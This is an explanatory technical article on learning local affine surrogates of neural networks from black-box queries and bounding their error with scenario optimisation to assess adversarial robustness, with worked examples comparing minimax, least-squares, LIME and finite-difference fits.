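# Learning a local affine surrogate of a neural network from black-box queries, and bounding its error with scenario optimisation

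## What is being approximated, and why

A local affine surrogate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs that approximates a neural network in a small region around one input. Anyone who can send inputs to the network and read its outputs can fit one without seeing the network's weights. Scenario optimisation, a theory from robust control engineering, then uses the largest error in that fit to bound the error, with stated confidence, over all but a small fraction of the region. Researchers combine the two to judge robustness, meaning whether a small change to an input can change the network's answer.

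### Scores, boxes and adversarial examples

A classifier network takes m numbers and returns n scores, one per class, so it is a function f from m-dimensional space to n-dimensional space. The class with the highest score is the predicted class. For pictures, the m numbers are pixel values. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has pictures of 28 by 28 pixels and ten classes, so m = 784 and n = 10. For a typical network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, m = 150,528 and n = 1,000.

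The region B(x̂, r) contains every input that differs from the input under study, x̂, by at most r in each coordinate. It is a box centred at x̂ with sides of length 2r, also called an L∞ ball. For images, r is often only a few steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, too small a change for the eye to notice.

Let ℓ be the correct class. The score difference Δ(x) has n − 1 entries, f_i(x) − f_ℓ(x) for each other class i, and all of them are negative exactly when the correct class scores higher than every other class. In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) call the network locally robust in B(x̂, r) if every entry of Δ(x) is negative for every x in the box. An adversarial example is an input in the box at which some entry is zero or positive.

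A toy case makes this concrete. Take a classifier with two inputs and three classes, A, B and C, and let the scores at x̂ = (0.5, 0.5) be 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4. The correct class is A, so Δ(x̂) = (−0.9, −1.6). Suppose that near x̂ the entry for B follows

Δ_B(x) = −0.9 + 5(x1 − 0.5) − 3(x2 − 0.5),

while C stays far behind. In a box of radius 0.1 the worst point is the corner (0.6, 0.4), where Δ_B = −0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.1. That is still negative, so the classifier is locally robust there. Widen the radius to 0.12 and the corner moves to (0.62, 0.38), where Δ_B = +0.06. Local robustness is gone, although the offending inputs fill a triangle that makes up only 1/480 of the box.

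Real networks fail in this way on pictures that look ordinary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error and found that a barely perceptible one could make it misclassify an image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the networks' linear nature, whereas earlier explanations had pointed to nonlinearity and overfitting. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with the example of a panda picture and a near-identical copy that the network labels differently.

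### What a query returns

A black-box query gives the network an input and reads its output, without access to the weights or gradients (the rates at which the scores change with each input). If the output contains all n scores, Δ(x) follows by subtraction. A commercial service may return less. Li and colleagues worked with an image-recognition service from Baidu that returns labels and scores for the top classes only, so Δ can be computed only for those classes.

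Commercial secrecy can limit an analyst to queries. Even people who own the weights may have to rely on queries, because the network may be too large or too unusual for tools that analyse weights directly. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) points out that verification tools need special procedures to translate a network into constraints, and that the techniques it surveyed could not handle networks that make random choices as they run.

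*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the latest report on an annual contest for such tools, gives a good example. One benchmark comes from database software in which a first network chooses which of several others will answer. Verification tools handle that switch badly, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the whole tree. A proof about the replacement need not hold for the original. Queries can be run on the original, switch included, and the number that Li and colleagues' method needs does not depend on the network's size or structure, though it grows with the number of inputs and classes.

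### Three established ways to judge local robustness

Formal verification tries to prove that Δ is negative over the entire box. Li and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Many tools therefore compute a set that is certain to contain every output the box can produce. If the whole set is on the safe side, the proof is finished. If part of it is not, the network may be unsafe or the approximation may be too loose, and the result is inconclusive until the tool splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again, which takes time. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that these tools typically handled hundreds to thousands of neurons. That is now out of date, since the 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters, though some of the tasks on it change only a single pixel. Many smaller problems still take too long. On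 six networks whose training was meant to make proofs easier, the competition's winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and for one of the six the share was 14.33 per cent. The vision transformers in the competition, a more complicated kind of image network, had only two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. A sound method gives no false proofs, but the software can have bugs, and eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked its counterexample.

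An adversarial attack searches the box for an input that the network misclassifies. Projected gradient descent, a popular attack, starts from a point in the box and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most weakens the prediction of the correct class, pulling it back whenever it leaves the box. This requires gradients, but other attacks use evolutionary search and need only queries. A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can run the input through the network and check the result, but a failed attack doesn't show that no such input exists. As Baluta and colleagues describe it, a successful attack puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change, and a verification puts a lower limit on it. Attacks also keep improving, so a network that looked robust last year may not look robust now. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designers built networks with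 hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding. They did this to catch verifiers that claim false proofs, but anyone who relied on the attack alone could also wrongly conclude that these networks are robust.

Statistical testing drops the requirement that every input in the box be safe. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case robustness is too strong a condition for practical networks, and that it is enough for a network to be robust with high probability over the inputs it will receive in use. The tester draws inputs at random, counts the failures and bounds the fraction of failures in the whole region, which Baluta and colleagues call the adversarial density. Their tool, PROVERO, needs only queries and independent samples. Direct estimation would take more than 55 million samples to decide whether the density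 is below 0.1, to within 0.001 and with a 1 per cent chance of error. At 70.9 milliseconds per sample, that is over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO first tests easier claims further from the threshold, and would reject the claim that the density is below 0.1 after 4,246 samples if the true density were 0.3.

Testing does not show where the failures are or how close the passing inputs came to failing. This matters because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Baluta and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the density of failures still matters for some purposes, such as randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The vote can tolerate a few bad inputs but not a high density of them. That is a fair answer for smoothing, but it does not help someone defending an ordinary classifier against an attacker who is searching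 for a single bad input.

### Fitting a simple function and studying that

A pass-or-fail test discards most of what a query returns. In the toy case, inputs with Δ_B = −0.01 and Δ_B = −0.9 both count as passes. Random testing in the box of radius 0.12 would hit the bad triangle about once in 480 draws. But three queries, at points not on one line, are enough to calculate the constant and two slopes of Δ_B, which give the worst corner and its value of +0.06 without any samples near it.

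The fourth idea is to fit a simple function to the sampled scores, bound its error, and analyse it in place of the network. The function is an affine surrogate, c0 + c1x1 + … + cmxm, with one for each entry of Δ. Its largest value over a box is easy to find, because each coordinate can be set separately to whichever end of its range gives the larger sum. The toy case is simple because Δ_B is already affine. A real network's score difference is generally not affine, so the surrogate has some error nearly everywhere, and a conclusion about the surrogate applies to the network only to the extent that this error can be bounded. The difficulty is that samples show the error only at the sampled points, not in the rest of the box.

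Control engineers had faced the same difficulty in another form. A designer may need controller settings that satisfy a constraint for every one of infinitely many possible values of something uncertain, such as the weight of an aircraft's load. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) studied the scenario approach, in which the designer draws a finite number of these values at random and enforces the constraint only for those. They proved that if the sample is large enough, the resulting solution violates only a small portion of the original constraints, and they gave an explicit bound on that portion. Campi and Garatti later made the result exact for one class of problems in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*.

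When the scenario approach is applied to a network, the surrogate's coefficients replace the controller's settings, and the input x replaces the uncertain load. Each x in the box adds one constraint, which is that the surrogate must lie within a margin λ of Δ(x). Li and colleagues built their tool DeepPAC on this translation. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, had already applied the scenario approach to networks with complicated or unknown models, to bound the probability of robust behaviour when noise disturbs the input. Li and colleagues add a fitted model of how the scores vary across the box. They describe a pass-or-fail test as also fitting a model, but a very poor one, a constant function that predicts a correct answer everywhere.

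### Two different chances of being wrong

Random sampling cannot deliver certainty, and two numbers describe what it delivers instead. People often run them together.

The error rate ε is the largest probability the user will accept that a new input drawn from the box breaks the claim. Li and colleagues draw inputs uniformly, so ε is also the largest fraction of the box's volume on which the claim may be false. With ε = 0.01, the claim may be false on up to 1% of the box.

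The significance level η is the largest probability the user will accept of drawing a random sample that leads to a false guarantee. This can happen when the sample misses the regions where the error bound fails, and those regions make up more than the allowed fraction ε of the box. The confidence is 1 − η. If a thousand people each drew their own sample and ran the procedure with η = 0.001, on average at most one would get a false guarantee. The other guarantees would be true, but each would still allow the bound to fail on up to a fraction ε of the box.

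The usual name for a guarantee with both allowances is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, where "probably" refers to η and "approximately" to ε. A network is PAC robust in B(x̂, r) if, with confidence 1 − η, the probability that Δ(x) is negative in every entry is at least 1 − ε. (In Baluta and colleagues' paper the letters differ: δ is the chance of a wrong answer and η a tolerance around the threshold.)

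Suppose ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, as in Li and colleagues' main comparison, and the network correctly classifies all 688 inputs drawn at random from the box. If more than 1 per cent of the box were bad, the chance of such a clean run would be below 0.99^688, which is just under 0.001. The clean run therefore establishes PAC robustness at those values. The toy classifier at radius 0.12 would produce a clean run about one time in four. The resulting guarantee would be true, since only 1/480 of its box is bad, and the classifier would be PAC robust but not locally robust.

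Reducing ε requires many more additional draws than reducing η by the same factor. Cutting η tenfold, to 0.0001, raises the number of draws from 688 to 917, whereas cutting ε tenfold instead, to 0.001, raises it to 6,905.

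## How close to affine a network is in a small region

Li and colleagues chose an affine function because they expected a network to behave like one inside a small box, reasoning that neural networks are differentiable almost everywhere. A differentiable function has a good affine approximation close to any given point, but differentiability doesn't determine how small the region must be. The function max(0, x) is differentiable everywhere except at 0, yet every affine function differs from it noticeably on an interval centred there.

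The error of the best affine fit comes from curvature in the scores and from kinks, which are places where the slope jumps. Which of these a network has depends on its activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

### Curvature

If the activation function is smooth, the scores have no kinks and Taylor's theorem bounds the error. Let g be one entry of Δ, let d = x − x̂, and let L be the largest curvature of g in any direction anywhere in the box. The tangent at x̂ then satisfies

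|g(x̂ + d) − g(x̂) − ∇g(x̂)·d| ≤ (L/2)‖d‖²,

where ∇g(x̂) is the list of slopes at x̂ and ‖d‖ is the ordinary length of d. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) contains a bound of the same form, for changes to a language model's internal activations. In a box with m inputs the corners lie at distance r√m from the centre, so the bound there is Lmr²/2. Halving r divides it by four.

A simple example is x² on the interval [−r, r]. The tangent at 0 is the constant 0, which is too low by r² at both ends. The constant r²/2 is better, since it is too high by r²/2 at 0 and too low by r²/2 at the ends. No affine function does better, because its value at 0 is the average of its values at −r and r. If it stays within λ of x² at all three points, its value at 0 is at most λ and its average at the ends is at least r² − λ. The value and the average are equal, so r² − λ ≤ λ, and λ is at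 least r²/2. A surrogate that minimises the largest error therefore has half the tangent's largest error in this example.

### Kinks

The most common activation function with a kink is ReLU, which computes max(0, z). The best affine approximation to max(0, x) on [−r, r] is x/2 + r/4. It is too low by r/4 at both ends and too high by r/4 in the middle, and by the same averaging argument, no affine function does better. This error shrinks only in proportion to r. Reducing r from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the best error for x² from 0.005 to 0.00005, but for max(0, x) only from 0.025 to 0.0025.

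If the kink is at distance t from the centre, the best error is zero for r ≤ t, because the interval has not reached the kink. For r > t it is (r² − t²)/(4r), which approaches r/4 as the interval widens.

Suppose a neuron with many inputs contributes a·max(0, w·x) to the score, and its kink passes through the centre of the box, placed at 0 for simplicity. Each coordinate can move by r in either direction, so w·x ranges from −r‖w‖₁ at one corner to r‖w‖₁ at the opposite corner. Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Along the line between these corners, the problem is the same as in one dimension, and the best affine error is |a|·r·‖w‖₁/4.

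This error can be large even when r is tiny, because ‖w‖₁ has one term for each of the m inputs. Networks are commonly initialised by drawing each weight at random with variance 2/m, which makes ‖w‖₁ about 1.13√m. With r = 4/255 and a = 1, the error is then 0.12 for the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit and 1.7 for the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph. Random points in the box seldom come near the two corners where the error is this large, because the contributions of different pixels to w·x mostly cancel. For such a neuron with MNIST inputs, the size of w·x is typically about 0.8r at a random point, while its maximum is 32r. The margin of a surrogate fitted to random samples can therefore be much smaller than the worst error in the box.

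### How many pieces a box contains

A ReLU network is composed of affine maps and ReLUs, so it is exactly affine on any region where no ReLU's input changes sign. These are called linear regions, and together they cover the input space. If the box lies inside one of them, an affine surrogate can match the network there with no error.

In principle, a network's affine pieces can be extremely small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a known construction that makes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons, so 34 neurons are enough for 1,024 teeth. Although the sawtooth is differentiable almost everywhere, if its values range from 0 to 1, the best affine fit on an interval from one peak to the next has a maximum error of 1/2.

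Networks in practice are very different from the sawtooth. Slight random noise in the sawtooth's weights removes much of its structure, and Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialised network the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST to between 95 and 98 per cent accuracy and counted the pieces along lines through the training examples. The count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. Across 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the average distance to the nearest kink was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons.

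That is still a short distance. For a network of 192 neurons, it is between 0.002 and 0.008, or half a brightness step to two steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A box with a radius of four steps will usually cross a kink, even in a network this small. ReLU networks are locally linear, but usually on a smaller scale than the boxes people want to check, so their local linearity doesn't justify the surrogate.

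The fit can still be good when the region contains kinks, because the slope may change very little across each one. Many faint kinks may cause less error than a single sharp one. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) gives evidence that neighbouring pieces in large trained networks can become more alike, and argues that the number of pieces is therefore a fragile measure of nonlinearity.

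### Measurements on trained networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured nonlinearity by sampling random points from a box, much as DeepPAC does. They used a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activations, and 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Around each picture, they drew two random points from the box of radius 4/255 and a third at a random position on the line between them. An affine function's value at the third point equals the matching weighted average of its values at the other two, so they took the squared difference between the network's value and that average as the error.

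The comparison covers ordinary training and two alternatives. Adversarial training uses pictures that an attack has altered to fool the network, and the other method penalises steep slopes at the unaltered pictures. The last column of the table gives the curvature divided by the slope, computed from 3,200 pictures.

| Training | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy under attack | Mean squared linearity error | Curvature ÷ slope |
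|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 0% | 3.55 × 10⁻³ | about 10⁴ |
| Slope penalty | 78% | 52% | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 77% | 56% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.17 |

Taking square roots gives errors of about 0.06 for the ordinary network and 0.003 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of about 20. A minority of pictures dominates these averages. On a logarithmic average, which gives less weight to extreme cases, even the ordinary network is off by only about 0.005. Some of the improvement comes from the robust networks being flatter, since a function that hardly changes can't deviate much from an affine one. But the last column adjusts for slope and still falls by more than three orders of magnitude, so the function is also straighter.

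These numbers don't directly apply to a surrogate for Δ, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually log(1 + Σ exp Δᵢ), where the sum is over the wrong classes. This function is nonlinear even when every Δᵢ is affine. It is also nearly flat when every Δᵢ is very negative, which hides any nonlinearity in Δ. The comparison between training methods is still informative, but the figures can't be read as margins.

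Earlier work looked for the worst point in the box. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, used 50 steps of gradient search to find the largest gap between the loss and its tangent. Their networks classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the radius was 8/255. The gap was of the order of 10 when adversarial training used attacks of one or two steps, and of the order of 0.1 when it used four or more. Accuracy on clean pictures was between 83 and 88 per cent in every case, but accuracy under a strong attack was zero for the networks trained with one or two steps and about 46 per cent for those trained with four or more. Training against weak attacks had produced a jagged loss surface, which defeats such attacks without making the network any safer.

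Qin and colleagues then penalised the loss's departure from linearity directly during training. With two search steps per update, the penalty made the loss about as close to linear as adversarial training with 20 steps did. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) had already linked adversarial training to lower curvature, and it also includes less direct evidence that adversarial training makes the loss closer to linear. On an exactly affine function, a single attack step can reach the worst corner of the region. After adversarial training, single-step attacks were about as effective as many-step attacks, whereas on ordinary networks many-step attacks were far more effective.

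A network can be nearly affine in a small region without being robust there. Qin and colleagues bound the change in the loss by the change that the tangent predicts plus the gap, and the predicted change can be large even when the gap is small. The toy classifier from earlier is exactly affine but still fails at radius 0.12 because it is steep.

Architecture matters as well as training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with smooth activations and retrained it with the slope penalty. The smooth network was nearly as accurate and robust as it was under adversarial training. With ReLUs, the same penalty sharply reduced accuracy on clean images and added little robustness. This may be because penalising the slope at one point has limited influence on the network's behaviour beyond the next kink.

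The length of training can also change the number of kinks near the data. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images and tracked the density of kinks around them. Late in training, the density dropped and robustness to attack rose. They caution that the pattern is more complicated in other settings. A training penalty can also push the kinks away from the training points, and *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the resulting pieces are visibly larger than those of an ordinarily trained network.

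There is less evidence on the effect of radius. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) gives an upper bound on the number of linear pieces around each data point, which is relatively low when the radius is small. Qin and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that keeping a network nearly affine over a wider box lowers its accuracy. Accuracy on clean images was 72.7 per cent with the linearity penalty at radius 4/255, and 51.2 per cent at 16/255.

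### Large language models

Recent work on language models often uses the phrase "local linearity", but seldom to describe behaviour over a box of inputs. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) studies how shifting a model's internal neurons changes its output. The response was less linear when the shifts were larger or more neurons moved together, and more linear in larger models, perhaps because each neuron then has less influence. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares the slopes of individual layers at different internal states, drawn from related prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, these slopes had a similar overall structure across states. Both results fit the Taylor picture, but neither gives the error of an affine fit from a model's inputs to its scores.

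*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, a matrix computed for a particular input and applied to it reproduces the output with an error of about one part in a million. This doesn't show that the matrix would work as a surrogate, which must also be accurate at nearby inputs. The method computes the matrix by holding some of the network's internal factors constant at their values for that input. Doing the same to x², written as x·x, with one factor fixed at 3 gives 3x, which is exact at x = 3. But the true slope there is 6, so 3x becomes inaccurate as soon as x changes.

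### Taking the maximum over classes

So far each wrong class has had its own score difference and its own surrogate, which means 999 surrogates for 1,000 classes. For large problems, Li and colleagues offer the option of fitting a single surrogate to the largest of the differences, and they acknowledge that this sacrifices linearity.

The loss of linearity comes from the maximum itself. For two wrong classes with score differences u and v,

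max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v),

which is the same as adding one more ReLU neuron. Even if u and v are both exactly affine, their maximum has a kink wherever the two classes tie. If the tie passes through the centre of the box, the best affine error is r/4 times the sum of the absolute differences between their slopes. With u = −1 + x and v = −1 − x, for instance, the maximum is −1 + |x| and the error is r/2.

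More classes can add more kinks, all of which bend the function upwards because a maximum of affine functions is convex. These kinks cannot cancel each other, unlike kinks inside a network, which can partly cancel because some neurons contribute with a negative sign. If one wrong class scores higher than the others throughout the box, taking the maximum adds no kinks.

In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests at radius 4/255, separate surrogates confirmed 30 and 29 of 50 images as robust on two networks, while the single surrogate confirmed 10 and 6. One would expect the extra kinks to lower the single surrogate's count, but they can't explain the whole gap, because the separate surrogates were tested with ten classes and the single surrogate with 1,000.

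### What a wide margin costs

The error bound is valid however far the network is from affine, because the scenario theorem needs no assumption about the shape of Δ. It would hold for the sawtooth, for example. A poor fit produces a wide margin λ, which can prevent the analysis from showing that a robust network is robust.

Suppose Δ(x) = −0.2 − max(0, x) on [−r, r]. It never rises above −0.2, so the classifier is robust for every r. The best affine surrogate is −0.2 − x/2 − r/4, with error margin λ = r/4. Adding the margin gives the upper bound −0.2 − x/2, which is largest at x = −r, where it equals −0.2 + r/2. For r = 0.1 this is −0.15, which confirms robustness, but for r = 1 it is +0.3, so the analysis is inconclusive.

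## Fitting the surrogate from queries

The examples so far gave Δ as a formula, so algebra was enough to find the best affine fit and its margin. An analyst with only query access must instead get both from sampled scores.

### The minimax fit

Li and colleagues use a procedure with four steps:

1. Draw K inputs independently and uniformly from the box B(x̂, r).
2. Query the network at each input and record all n scores.
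3. Calculate Δ at each input from its scores.
4. Choose the coefficients of all n − 1 surrogates, together with a single margin λ, so that λ is as small as possible while every surrogate stays within λ of its entry of Δ at every sampled input.

The last step is an optimisation problem:

minimise λ

subject to −λ ≤ c_i0 + c_i1·x1 + … + c_im·xm − Δ_i(x) ≤ λ, for every sampled x and every wrong class i.

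Li and colleagues also set an upper and a lower limit for each coefficient. The sampled inputs and the values of Δ_i are already known, so the problem is linear in its unknowns, which are the coefficients and λ. Standard software can therefore solve it as a linear programme and find the global minimum. There are (m + 1)(n − 1) coefficients plus λ, and each sample adds two constraints for every wrong class, or 2K(n − 1) in all. The result is a minimax fit, meaning that it minimises the maximum error in the sample.

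Campi, Calafiore and Garatti (2009), in *Interval predictor models*, had fitted bands to noisy measurements in much the same way. Their band can widen as the input grows, whereas Li and colleagues' band has the same width everywhere. Campi and colleagues also show that a more flexible surrogate can narrow the band but weaken the guarantee. With 300 noisy readings of a sine curve, adding a cubic term to a quadratic fit cut the band's average width by about a third. The share of new readings that the band was guaranteed to contain fell from 92 to 90 per cent, because the fit had one more unknown.

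### A fit to five points

If the black box is max(0, x) on [−1, 1] and the five random inputs are −0.8, −0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the linear programme returns the surrogate 0.529x + 0.235 with λ = 0.188.

| x | max(0, x) | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.076 | +0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.288 | +0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.553 | −0.047 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.712 | −0.188 |

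The points at −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 determine this result. The line is too low at the outer two and too high at the middle one, all by the same amount. Lowering it at 0.1 would also lower it at −0.8 or 0.9, where it is already too low, so no other line has a smaller maximum error. The points at −0.3 and 0.6 lie inside the band, and deleting them would not change the result. In scenario optimisation, the other three points are called support constraints, and the bound for unseen inputs depends on the maximum number of support constraints there can be.

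All five samples lie within the band, but the network's output falls outside it on about 24 per cent of the interval. For negative x the error is 0.529x + 0.235, which stays between −0.188 and 0.188 only from x = −0.8 to x = −0.089. For positive x it is 0.235 − 0.471x, which stays within those limits only from x = 0.1 to x = 0.9. The band therefore misses a stretch of 0.2 at the left end, 0.189 around the kink and 0.1 at the right end, a total of 0.489 out of an interval of length 2. At x = −1 the error reaches 0.294 in magnitude.

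The fitted λ is also smaller than 0.25, the smallest margin any affine function can achieve on the whole interval. No sample can give a fitted λ above 0.25, because the affine function that stays within 0.25 on the whole interval also does so at the sampled points. With only two samples, the fitted line passes through both points and λ = 0. For an MNIST digit, an affine function has 785 coefficients and can usually match any 785 samples exactly. A small λ is therefore not evidence of a good fit unless the number of samples used is also known.

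### Least squares, LIME and finite differences

There are simpler ways to get an affine surrogate, several of which need fewer queries. This table gives query counts for 784 inputs.

| Method | What it minimises | Queries | One wrong answer | Error statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Largest error in the sample | 35,365 for nine wrong classes at ε = 0.4, η = 0.001 | Can widen the whole band | At most λ at every sample and, by the scenario theorem, on most of the box |
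| Least squares | Sum of squared errors | At least 785 | Matters less as the sample grows | Average squared error |
| LIME, for tabular data | Weighted sum of squared errors on simplified features | 5,000 by default | Matters less as the sample grows | Coefficients settle as the sample grows |
| Finite differences | Nothing; slopes come directly from pairs of queries | 785 | Spoils one slope, or all of them if it is the answer at the centre | Error of the slopes, if the curvature is known |

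Applying ordinary least squares to the five points above gives 0.548x + 0.265. This line's root-mean-square error is 0.147, slightly below the minimax line's 0.151, but its largest error is 0.220, compared with 0.188 for the minimax line. Least squares takes much less computation, since it only requires solving m + 1 linear equations, and Li and colleagues use it for a first rough fit on large images.

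The average squared error over the box limits how much of the box can have a large error. If the average is 0.0001, the squared error can exceed 0.01, and so the error can exceed 0.1, on at most 1 per cent of the box. But a least-squares fit gives only the average over the points it used, which is usually lower than the average over the whole box.

Minimax fits are more sensitive to bad data than least-squares fits. Suppose the query at 0.6 wrongly returns 1.6. The minimax surrogate becomes x + 0.5 and λ rises from 0.188 to 0.5, while the least-squares slope rises from 0.548 to 0.817. In a sample of thousands, one wrong answer would hardly affect least squares, but the minimax band would still have to widen to include it. Campi and colleagues allow the user to discard some points, which weakens the guarantee. In one of their examples, about 2 per cent of readings were off by a whole unit.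 Discarding 10 of 300 points narrowed the band by 83 per cent, and the guaranteed share of new readings inside it fell from 93.5 to 86.4 per cent.

Whether to discard an odd value from a neural network depends on where it came from. If repeating the query gives a normal answer, the first answer was a transmission fault and can be discarded without harm. If the same value comes back, it was produced by the network and may be near an adversarial example, so discarding it would hide what the analyst is looking for.

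LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used tool for explaining single predictions. For tabular data, it divides the range of each feature into four bins and replaces each sampled value with 1 if it falls in the same bin as the value in the input being explained, and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear function of these ones and zeros by least squares, giving more weight to samples near the input.

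The bins make LIME unsuitable for bounding scores over a box, because a feature that is only 0 or 1 cannot represent a slope within a bin. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed this with the linear model 10x1 − 10x2, which an affine function of the original inputs would fit exactly. The two slopes are equal in size, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they narrowed the weighting from a width of 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished. They also proved that, even with many samples, the surrogate's value at the input under study is generally wrong.

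Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, also found that LIME fails to reproduce the model's output at the input it explains. They force their own surrogate to match that output. This suits an explanation, since users expect the listed contributions to add up to the actual prediction, but it can make an error bound larger. On [−1, 1], forcing the line for max(0, x) through the correct value at 0 doubles the smallest possible margin, from 0.25 to 0.5. Similarly, Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower squared error than their method because it didn't have to match the model's output at that input. Their guarantees cover average errors, so they don't supply a margin either.

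Finite differences estimate the gradient of Δ without fitting. The analyst queries the centre of the box, moves one input at a time by a small step h, and divides each change in Δ by h. According to *Gradient and Hessian approximations in Derivative Free Optimization* (2020), this and related estimates take between m + 1 and 2m + 2 queries for m inputs. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) found finite differences much more efficient than methods that average over random directions, even when the function values contain bounded noise.

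Those results concern the slope at a single point, which is what an optimiser needs. A surrogate has to be accurate across the box, and an affine function that matches the slope at the centre can be inaccurate elsewhere. If the centre lies just to the right of the kink in max(0, x), a small step gives a slope of 1. In a box of radius 1, the resulting line has an error of almost 1 at the left end, about four times the minimax error.

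### How much the coefficients vary between runs

All the methods that use random samples give a somewhat different surrogate each time they are run. *S-LIME* (2021) trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on breast cancer data and used LIME to explain the same prediction 100 times, drawing 1,000 new samples each time. LIME picked five features per run, but only three features appeared consistently across runs.

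The surrogate's coefficients settle as the sample grows, but theory gives little guidance on how large the sample should be. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that the coefficients approach fixed values and gives a sample size sufficient to bring them within a chosen distance of those values. With ten features, outputs between −1 and 1, a distance of 0.1, a 1 per cent chance of failure and LIME's default settings, the formula gives about 10²⁰ samples. The paper's experiments used only thousands and agreed well with the predicted values, so the formula is too conservative for deciding when to stop sampling.

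Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version closer to the surrogates discussed here. It uses ordinary least squares, without bins or weights, on samples from a normal distribution around the input. They proved that its slopes converge to the model's average gradient over that distribution. The result is similar for samples drawn uniformly from a box, but the average gives more weight to gradients near the middle.

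Averaging makes the slopes change gradually as the centre moves. Agarwal and colleagues showed that moving the centre by a distance s changes the list of slopes by at most Gs/(2σ), where G is the steepest gradient and σ is the spread of the samples. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it loosens as the neighbourhood shrinks. The number of queries their theory requires grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. In practice they needed far fewer. Choosing queries cleverly may not improve this scaling much. The method in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) picks each new query for the information it should add, but the number of queries that its analysis shows to be sufficient still grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the inverse square of the error.

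*GLIME* (2023) reports that LIME becomes unstable when the neighbourhood is small, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that a smaller spread made their version settle faster. The weighting probably explains most of the difference. LIME draws samples widely and then gives distant ones almost no weight, so few samples count when the neighbourhood is narrow. Agarwal and colleagues drew all their samples nearby. *GLIME* also reports that LIME without weights was more stable in small neighbourhoods, which supports this explanation. The minimax procedure draws directly from the box, so it doesn't waste samples in this way either.

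Stable coefficients don't imply a good fit. If the scores follow a fine sawtooth across the box, least squares will give almost the same nearly flat line every time, with large errors all along it.

### The size of the linear programme

The minimax programme becomes very large even for small images. For an MNIST digit, the nine surrogates have 785 × 9 = 7,065 coefficients, and λ is one more unknown. With η = 0.001 and a very lax error rate of ε = 0.4, the sample-size formula that Li and colleagues use requires 35,365 inputs. Each input adds 18 constraints, for a total of 636,570.

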